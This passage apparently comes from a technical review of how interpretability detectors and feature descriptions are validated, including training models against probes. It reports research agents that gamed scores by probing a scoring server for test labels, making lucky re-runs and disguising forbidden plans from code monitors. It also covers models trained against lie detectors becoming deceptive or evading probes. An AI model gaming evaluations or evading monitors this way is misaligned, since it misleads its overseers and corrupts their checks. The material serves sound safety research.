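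A refined description won for 63.5% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original competed with up to four refined descriptions, so if all five were equally good, a refined one would win 80% of the time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando nevertheless take these results as a consistent improvement over the original.

The breakdown by round gives the share of features for which each description won. Equal quality would put about 20% in every column.

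| Model writing the descriptions | Features | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
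| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude, the original description won for 10 of 60 features, close to the 12 expected if refinement made no difference. With Gemini, it won for 62 of 300, close to the expected 60. With GPT-4o mini, it won nearly twice as often as expected, which suggests that the refined descriptions were worse on average.

The 80% figure is approximate. If the system stopped early on some features, it had fewer refined descriptions to compare with the original, and the chance figure for those features is lower (67% with two refined descriptions). The 80% figure also assumes that the refined descriptions differ from one another as much as they differ from the original. If all four were near-copies of one another, they would score about the same, and the chance figure would be closer to 50%. So some of the 79–83% could reflect real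 improvement, but the experiment can't show how much.

The choice of measures adds to the uncertainty, because the same seven were used to guide the revisions and to pick the winner. Four of them rely on a language model's judgement, and another two summarise the same activations in different ways. In one measure, a language model sees a text that activates the feature, with one or two random words highlighted, and judges whether those words fit the description. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so a description vague enough to fit any word would get a perfect score.

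The scores are also noisy. Two refined descriptions of the feature that responds to informal French had almost the same wording, and both mentioned informal French and troubleshooting. Yet the difference in activation between matching and non-matching prompts was 2.53 standard deviations for one and −0.72 for the other. The scores probably differ so much because the system writes new test prompts for each description.

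The French feature is still good evidence that refinement can correct a wrong description, since the original had missed the language entirely. But the win rates don't show that refined descriptions are generally better. A fairer test would choose one refined description per feature and compare it with the original on new examples, using a measure that played no part in the refinement. The refined description would then have a 50% chance of winning by luck alone. Alternatively, the refined descriptions could compete with several one-attempt descriptions. Each of these would take one language model call per feature, as the original did, while refinement took 13.

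### Interpretability as a proxy for steering

Researchers often prefer SAEs whose features a language model can explain well, partly because they expect such features to be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

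The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they took 100 features from each SAE and added each feature's direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. They used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to measure the result.

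They then compared every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Apart from a correction for ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Picking the more interpretable of two SAEs would therefore give the better one for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with around 500 or more active features per token.

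Many features have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only features with a large effect. They amplified each feature, measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next word changed, and kept the features that changed it most. Average steering scores at least roughly doubled, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. Their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero.

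Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that interpretability is a poor proxy in general. The confidence intervals of the two correlations overlap. The researchers also tried several subsets of high-impact features for each SAE and kept the best steering score. Because the scores are noisy, this inflates the average and adds random variation that would weaken any correlation.

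The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better. It also didn't test detection, where a clear description may matter more. But someone who needs an SAE for steering should measure steering directly. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng and colleagues found a similar mismatch, where the SAE with the most safety features had the lowest average explanation score.

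### Agents with unlimited submissions

AI agents can now run such searches with little supervision, and two Anthropic studies from 2026 recorded how their agents gamed the score. These agents were looking for better ways to train models rather than for features, but as in a feature search, they proposed candidates, received scores and built on whatever scored best.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. If $a$ is the accuracy of the trained model, the score is

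$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. PGR stands for performance gap recovered. On data about which of two chat replies people prefer, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

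The researchers had removed all the correct labels from the agents' working environment. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score, and they could do this as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues recorded several ways in which the agents raised their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On coding questions, it grouped the solutions by which language model had written them, and used the fact that some models were right more often.
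- Agents retrained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next generation of models.
- Agents recovered test labels from the server. They changed one prediction, left the others alone, and checked whether the score rose.
- On coding questions, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions, which made both the weak and the strong model unnecessary.

On a yes-or-no test, an agent can learn the label for a question by changing that prediction and seeing whether the score rises or falls, so it could recover all 1,000 labels of a 1,000-question test with 1,001 submissions. The agents did this only for the five examples they were least certain about.

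The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. They acknowledge that with unlimited submissions, their test set was effectively a validation set, which is used for making choices. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high even where no agent cheated.

### A stricter set-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to prevent such problems. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. Before an agent could train a model, one monitor checked its code for forbidden data and another checked that the code matched a written description of the method. An additional benchmark was hidden from the agents. Afterwards,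 a third monitor read the records of their actions and reasoning.

That monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. The cases fall into three categories, and some belong to more than one:

| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Re-ran the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor | 10 |
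| Disguised a forbidden plan in its description of the method | 8 |

One agent described its re-runs as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. No flagged attempt became a method that the researchers reported. But the 2.4% rate includes only cheating that the monitor could detect. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

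Agents can also raise a score without cheating, by changing behaviour they should have left alone. In a larger run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers measured ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once and rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed this check, as did 69 of the 73 rejected submissions. The best submission that passed got 21.6. Without the check, the winner would have been a model that looked safer partly because it was less helpful.

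The researchers also checked whether methods ranked higher on the leaderboard did more to reduce deception in automated audits, in which one model invents scenarios and scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, but the top method scored 5.7, which is no better given the margin of error. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. The researchers tested only four methods for each behaviour, so they can't say whether progress stops halfway up the leaderboard.

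### A run that looked successful

People who supervise such searches may not notice the gaming. At Arcadia Impact, a group working on AI alignment, a small team of Claude agents spent about 16 hours on a task that involved teaching a model made-up sets of related concepts. The system scored each submission on held-out data and posted the result to a leaderboard. The score rose steadily, and the researcher reported that the run had gone well and all the agents had stayed focused.

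The team then used what it calls a check-in. It copied an agent's conversation partway through the run, asked the copy what it was working on, and had another model rate how closely the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intent. Drops in this rating led the team to three agents. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public measure was uninformative and started optimising the held-out score directly. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

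The run still produced useful work, so the researcher's overall judgement was not necessarily wrong. But the rising score didn't show that some submissions were attempts to win by luck. A researcher made the opposite mistake in a task where a language model graded a blog post, dismissing a whole run as worthless although check-ins found periods of real research in it. After restarting with an empty memory, one agent had begun collecting new data, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

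### Countermeasures and their limits

A hidden test set is the usual protection against luck, and it works best if researchers use it only once. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents couldn't read it. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours. But the researchers also used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the ones they chose, and they relied on the audits instead. EleutherAI's lie detectors had a similar problem on the contest leaderboard.

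A hidden test also fails if it contains the same shortcut as the data used in the search. Wen and colleagues also tested on mathematics questions from a different source and harder coding questions from the same source, and the agents' shortcuts still worked. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They also applied two methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. A third method, tried on Anthropic's training system, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

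Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but kept using the same tricks. A limit also does little to reduce the winner's luck. Cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers the winner's expected luck from $3.2\sigma$ to $2.5\sigma$, whereas making the test set four times as large halves $\sigma$.

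Researchers can also require a hypothesis in advance. Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper on its method, without results, and froze the text before scoring. This stops an agent from inventing a justification for whatever happened to work. Freezing the text doesn't correct for the number of attempts, since the best of 150 methods will look too good even if each has a frozen paper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers, whose ideas had only one attempt each. In a feature search, researchers can write down what the feature should respond to before running new examples, and report how many features they considered.

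Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. When they gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

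The measures have to fail in different ways for this to work, and the seven that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used overlap too much. Requiring only a minimum score on a measure can also be too lenient. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their instruction-following test used 200 prompts, so it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods scored lower on that test for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

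Reading the logs can reveal gaming that no score reflects, as check-ins with the agents did at Arcadia Impact. But a few agents can produce hundreds of submissions in a day, so people must rely on language models to read most of the logs, and a researcher who already thinks the run went well may ask the models to look for the wrong things. The Arcadia team also found that agents described their work in increasingly obscure language over a run. An agent can also lie in a check-in, so it is best to compare its answers with its submissions.

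## Training a model on a feature's score

Developers can use a detector's score to train a model as well as to choose among features. If a probe can tell deceptive responses from honest ones, a developer could train the model to get lower scores from the probe and hope that it becomes more honest. One reason to try this is that ordinary training rewards responses that look good to a person or another model, and deceptive responses can look good. But the developer may then no longer be able to use the probe to check the result.

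### Loss, reward or labeller

The most direct method adds the score to the training loss. Wehner and Fritz did this when they fine-tuned a model on toxic comments and tried to stop it from becoming toxic:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h), \qquad p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next token, $p(h)$ is the probe's estimate that the activation $h$ is toxic, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The probe stays fixed while the model changes. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $h$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, so each training step pushes the activations away from the probe's direction $w$. This changes what the model writes only if the new activations lead to different words.

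A reward in reinforcement learning instead acts on the responses, making well-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, with deception scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If training raises the share of the second reply to 90%, the average falls to 0.18, although neither reply's score has changed.

The two kinds of pressure can also act together, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the response $y$, and $s_\theta(y)$ the detector's score for it. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

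$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big]$$

When a model is trained to lower the score, the gradient has two terms. The first makes high-scoring responses rarer, and the second lowers the score of a given response by changing the activations behind it. Researchers can remove the second term by treating the score as a constant when computing the gradient. The activations will still shift as the model learns, which can make the detector less accurate. Researchers can keep that shift from affecting the reward by running the detector on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the responses.

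A detector can also label data for preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may move from it. The detector acts only once, before training starts. Its mistakes become wrong labels, but the model cannot try out new responses on it. That changes if the developer uses the labels to train a reward model and then does reinforcement learning, because the model can then try responses on an imitation of the detector.

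With any of these methods, a model trained against a detector can come to satisfy the detector without changing the behaviour.

### Toxicity probes in two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz tested the first and third methods in October 2025. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, and had it reply to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labeled which replies were toxic. They fitted each probe to 500 replies and trained the model on about 10,000 comments. For preference training, the model generated five replies to each comment. The reply with the lowest probe score was used as the chosen one, and the reply with the highest score as the rejected one.

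They then measured the AUROC of three sets of probes on the trained model: the probes used in training, similar probes held out of training, and new probes fitted after training. Before training, 22–23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-back probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
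| Fine-tuning, penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, text classifier as labeller | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, 1 probe as labeller | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, 10 probes as labeller | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

(In the first row, training did not use the probes at all.)

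After training with a penalty from one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942 and a new probe's was 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting a probe after training recovers detection, and that there is therefore little need for a collection of probes. But the penalty had little effect on toxicity. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies, well within the noise. In a separate comparison of penalty settings, the rate never fell below 32%, even with 1,000 times the weight. Because the training hardly changed the model's behaviour, it was not a hard test of whether probes still work after training.

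Preference training reduced toxicity more clearly, and the probes used to label the pairs stayed accurate. Detection fell most when the text classifier chose the pairs instead of a probe, and even new probes then reached only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to distinguish pairs chosen by a probe encourages it to keep the features that the probe reads. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so this explanation needs more evidence.

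They also suspect that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies. This would barely change the AUROC, but a monitor that kept its old threshold would miss more toxic replies. Resetting the threshold or refitting the probe requires new labelled examples. These are easy to get for toxicity, because a classifier can recognise it in the text, but researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues argue.

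### Probes as rewards for fewer false claims

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims as supported or not, and the researchers fitted probes to its labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores feed into the reward. To discourage degenerate text, the researchers multiplied the probe score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

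Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The headline result, 58% fewer hallucinations, is for the whole system, which also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to pick the best. Of the 58 points, 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes later claims more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The trained model on its own hallucinates 10% less than the original. With the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model already hallucinated roughly 31% less, so about half of the headline result required no training on a probe's score.

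The reduction does not seem to come from making fewer claims, since the trained model on its own made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini graded the final answers with much the same procedure that produced the probes' labels, so the grades and labels could share errors, although the researchers also checked results by hand.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, reports that the probes remained usable as monitors after training. The evidence comes from two sets of probes. On the trained model, the probes that detect hallucinations had 85% precision and 56% recall when corrections went into the answer, and 88% and 61% when they did not. But the reward never included these probes' scores, so this result is weak evidence about what happens to a probe when a model is trained on its score. The probes that grade corrections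 did supply the reward, so their result is more relevant, though it comes from a single run. They were about equally good at picking the best of 32 corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or those of the frozen original.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model during training, and think it plausible that the model would learn to evade them with further optimisation. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells a machine-learning research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer. In July 2026 Goodfire announced that Silico had reproduced the hallucination results, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

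### Related experiments

The closest independent work is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), which used probes to make models less harmful or more honest. Libon and colleagues let gradients flow through the probe scores and added only a penalty for drifting from the original model. With fixed probes, harmfulness levelled off at a high value. When they updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell much further, and in a separate experiment Qwen3-14B became more honest on MASK. Among the versions that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability, they picked the one with the highest MASK score, so luck inflates the honesty result somewhat.

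Probes fitted after training detected both properties about as well as probes on the original models had. Libon and colleagues see this as evidence against a categorical ban on training with interpretability.

The models also developed an unintended habit of reinterpreting harmful requests, often doing this instead of refusing. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The answer is harmless, but a user whose innocent request sounded dangerous might get a similarly useless reply.

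Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, report a seemingly opposite result for harmfulness: a fixed direction produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, applying it to the model being trained and letting gradients pass through the score. Fel and colleagues measured their direction in a frozen copy of the original model and used the score as a reward, so the second term in the gradient was zero.

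In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained models not to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. The exploitation stopped, but letting gradients pass through the probe's score made the original probe much less accurate. A newly fitted linear probe still worked. Across their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

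In Goodfire's experiment, the model could do well by admitting that it was unsure. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which a lie gets a higher reward than the truth if nobody catches it. They imagined a company that employs cheap labellers, who prefer a pleasing lie, and expensive ones, who can recognise it. The company uses a lie detector to choose which responses the expensive labellers review.

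Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant about problems with its recommendations, and the assistant's records mention that it showed unsuitable content to minors. The researchers fitted a linear probe to 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They did not employ real labellers but assigned a value $R$ of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. The probability that the lie becomes the preferred answer is then

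$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one (the paper states 5% for the second).

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels with two methods. DPO learns from the fixed pairs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each question. A reward model trained on the labels then scores them. After training, the researchers measured how often the models lied. The examples below differ in the detector's recall during labelling.

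| Training method | Detector's recall | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The training method mattered because it determined how much the model could explore. With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70–75%, while with DPO it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. At 70% recall, the labels rank the lie higher in only about 30% of pairs (0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 12%). The model trained with DPO roughly learned the overall preference in the labels. GRPO let the model try out responses and reinforced whichever scored best, so a minority of bad labels was enough to make the model deceptive.

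Setting the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% gave a recall of about 68%, while a rate of 1% gave about 91%. The lower rate saves money because each false alarm sends an honest response to an expensive labeller. But with GRPO, it puts the detector close to the point where deception becomes the dominant behaviour.

The third condition is KL regularisation, which penalises drift from the original model. GRPO maximises

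$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give responses that the original would rarely give. With the detector at a recall of about 70%, the share of lies fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. Below $\beta = 0.05$, around 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty had much less effect at a recall of about 90%, and no significant effect with DPO. The penalty can only preserve honesty that the original model already has, so Cundy and Gleave recommend staying close to a trusted, honest model.

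They also recommend a recall above 90%, training methods with little exploration, and additional monitors that aren't used for labelling. A detector that had failed in labelling was still somewhat useful, because many lies from the deceptive GRPO model scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

The exact thresholds may not apply to other models. The study used one dataset, with training and test questions from the same source, and a simple rule instead of human judgement. When the researchers gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, deception generally became more common at the same recall. More capable models might also learn to exploit a detector from fewer of its mistakes. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could keep the drift penalty as strong as in this study.

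### The case for keeping interpretability out of training

The best-known objection comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on an AI's output, never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method. People use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and he argues that training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

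On this view, the important property of a detector is its independence from training. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still use internal evidence to check whether the model behaves well for the wrong reasons. If the developer also trains on that evidence and the detector stops flagging a problem, it is unclear what other evidence could show whether the problem is gone.

### Conditional defences

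Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique without claiming that developers should use it on their most advanced models. Some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching, may be easier to specify with a model's internals than with its outputs. All training optimises a proxy, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. How much training on internals damages monitoring is an empirical question, and he expects less damage when the model has an easy, acceptable way to satisfy the training signal.

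Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, because he does not yet trust any lie detector as a final check. Interpretability is a collection of methods, so training that breaks a linear probe may leave other methods intact. His critics reply that developers tend to use whatever works unless someone has shown that it causes harm, and that they may not keep a trustworthy detector in reserve. Nanda thought developers were unlikely to train frontier models this way soon because the engineering is difficult, but another researcher estimated that it would take a few days to implement.

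Nanda worries that regularly refitting the probe during training could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Libon and colleagues regularly refitted the probe during training and could still fit a working one afterwards. Their result is evidence against the concern, but it covers only two properties and fairly short training runs, so much longer training might still produce such a model.

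Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument as it applies to language models. He thinks the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any bad thought. He defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside its learned model of the world. But the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward does not directly change the belief, and wishing a friend were well does not make a person believe it.

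A language model has no such separation. Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar purpose, since training cannot change the copy whose activations the reward probes read, but the trained model still writes the text that the copy processes. Byrnes later qualified his argument, writing that even with separate beliefs and desires, the reward could reinforce a deception that happened to escape the detector. He considers the design worth studying but does not claim it would work.

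### The dispute in the summer of 2026

Goodfire's announcement about Silico in July 2026 revived the argument. Critics on social media accused the company of using the forbidden technique. Defenders answered that the rule does not distinguish between letting gradients pass through a probe and using its score as a reward, and that such methods had differed greatly in past experiments. They proposed a narrower rule that would let developers train on internals if they hold back other checks that are unlikely to fail along with the one used in training.

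That last condition is hard to verify. Wehner and Fritz's held-back probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but they all came from the same kind of data and the same text classifier, so they could make the same mistakes as that classifier. A check on deception would be more independent if it used different evidence, such as whether the model behaves as though it believes what it says.

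A detector can stop working even when it is excluded from training. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks in which writing the expected answer directly into the program was rewarded. Even without a probe in the reward, training changed how the models represented this behaviour. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe fitted to the behaviour itself scored 1.00. Given this result and the low score after the text classifier's preference training, a developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule still has to retest the detector on the finished model.

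*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different safeguard. The developer would keep the version of the model from before any training on interpretability, run the safety evaluations on it, and make it as widely available as the new version. This keeps at least one model whose detectors have not been targeted by training. But the two versions may behave differently, so evaluations of the old one cannot show that the new one is safe.

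## Comparing results with expert judgement

A developer who retests a detector after training needs someone to judge whether its flags are right. For deception or a hidden goal, this takes an expert who knows how a model can appear to have the property without having it. Experts cannot observe the property inside a model either, so their judgement is also a proxy. It is useful because their errors are likely to differ from those in the score that the search optimised.

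### What an expert's answer validates

The simplest method is to show experts passages on which a feature is active and ask them to rate how relevant the feature is to safety. A high rating supports the claim that the feature responds to the right subject but, like the ratings of Templeton and colleagues, it doesn't reveal the cases that the feature misses.

Researchers can also give an expert the feature's description and ask which new passages will activate it. If some of the passages almost fit the description, this tests whether the feature activates where the description implies and nowhere else. If half of the passages activate the feature, an expert who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. Accurate predictions validate the description, but the model may still not use the feature.

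In a blind comparison, experts choose between two explanations without knowing which method produced each one. This would fairly test whether Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's refined descriptions are better than the originals. However, experts may prefer the more detailed explanation, so they need fresh examples of the feature's activity to check both against.

These requests all concern a feature someone has already selected. To test a whole investigation, including the choice of where to look, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask experts to find it.

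### SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used relevance ratings to check features from reward models. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations, first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

To find safety features, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

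$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ across features. A positive score means that the feature is more active in chosen responses. The constant $C$ stops rare features from getting extreme scores. If $C$ is 200, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 30 and 10 scores only 0.08.

GPT-4o rated features from 1 (no safety relevance) to 5 (strongly safety-related). The ratings of the 100 features with the largest absolute scores clustered near 5. The ratings of 100 random features were spread more evenly, with a significantly lower mean and median. The random group matters because the researchers had trained the SAE partly on safety data, so even an arbitrary feature might look relevant.

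To check GPT-4o's ratings, Shi and colleagues drew 500 features at random and gave human annotators the same passages and instructions. The human and GPT-4o ratings were identical for over 80% of the features, differed by one or two points for around 15%, and never differed by more than two. The researchers do not report how many people rated the features, what expertise they had, or how well they agreed with one another. A random sample of 500 would contain only about three of the top 100 features, so the comparison provides little evidence about the features that the method selects.

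A relevance rating also doesn't show what a feature indicates. On Shi and colleagues' scale, unsafe content and refusals both get a 5. Some of the features they list are negative, meaning they are more active in rejected responses. GPT-4o and a human both described one of these as related to avoiding harm. In one of its examples, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may partly respond to needless refusals, and if so, a monitor would be wrong to treat it as a sign of dangerous text.

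The researchers also tested whether the features could be used to change a reward model. They kept 32 features rated 5, used them to score the training pairs, and swapped the chosen and rejected labels of the pairs that most strongly favoured safety. Swapping 5% of the labels this way lowered the smaller model's safety score on a benchmark from 92.3 to 71.8, while its chat score rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3. Swapping a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8. These results are better evidence than the ratings that the features capture something about safety in the data. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the safety score slightly, to 94.2, and removing more did not raise it further.

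### Agreement beyond chance

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most features are irrelevant. Suppose two raters judge 100 features:

| | Rater B: relevant | Rater B: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: relevant** | 4 | 5 |
| **Rater A: irrelevant** | 5 | 86 |

They agree on 90 features. But each of them calls only 9 features relevant, so they would agree on most features even if they had picked those 9 at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

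$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 0.09 \times 0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.91 \approx 0.836$$

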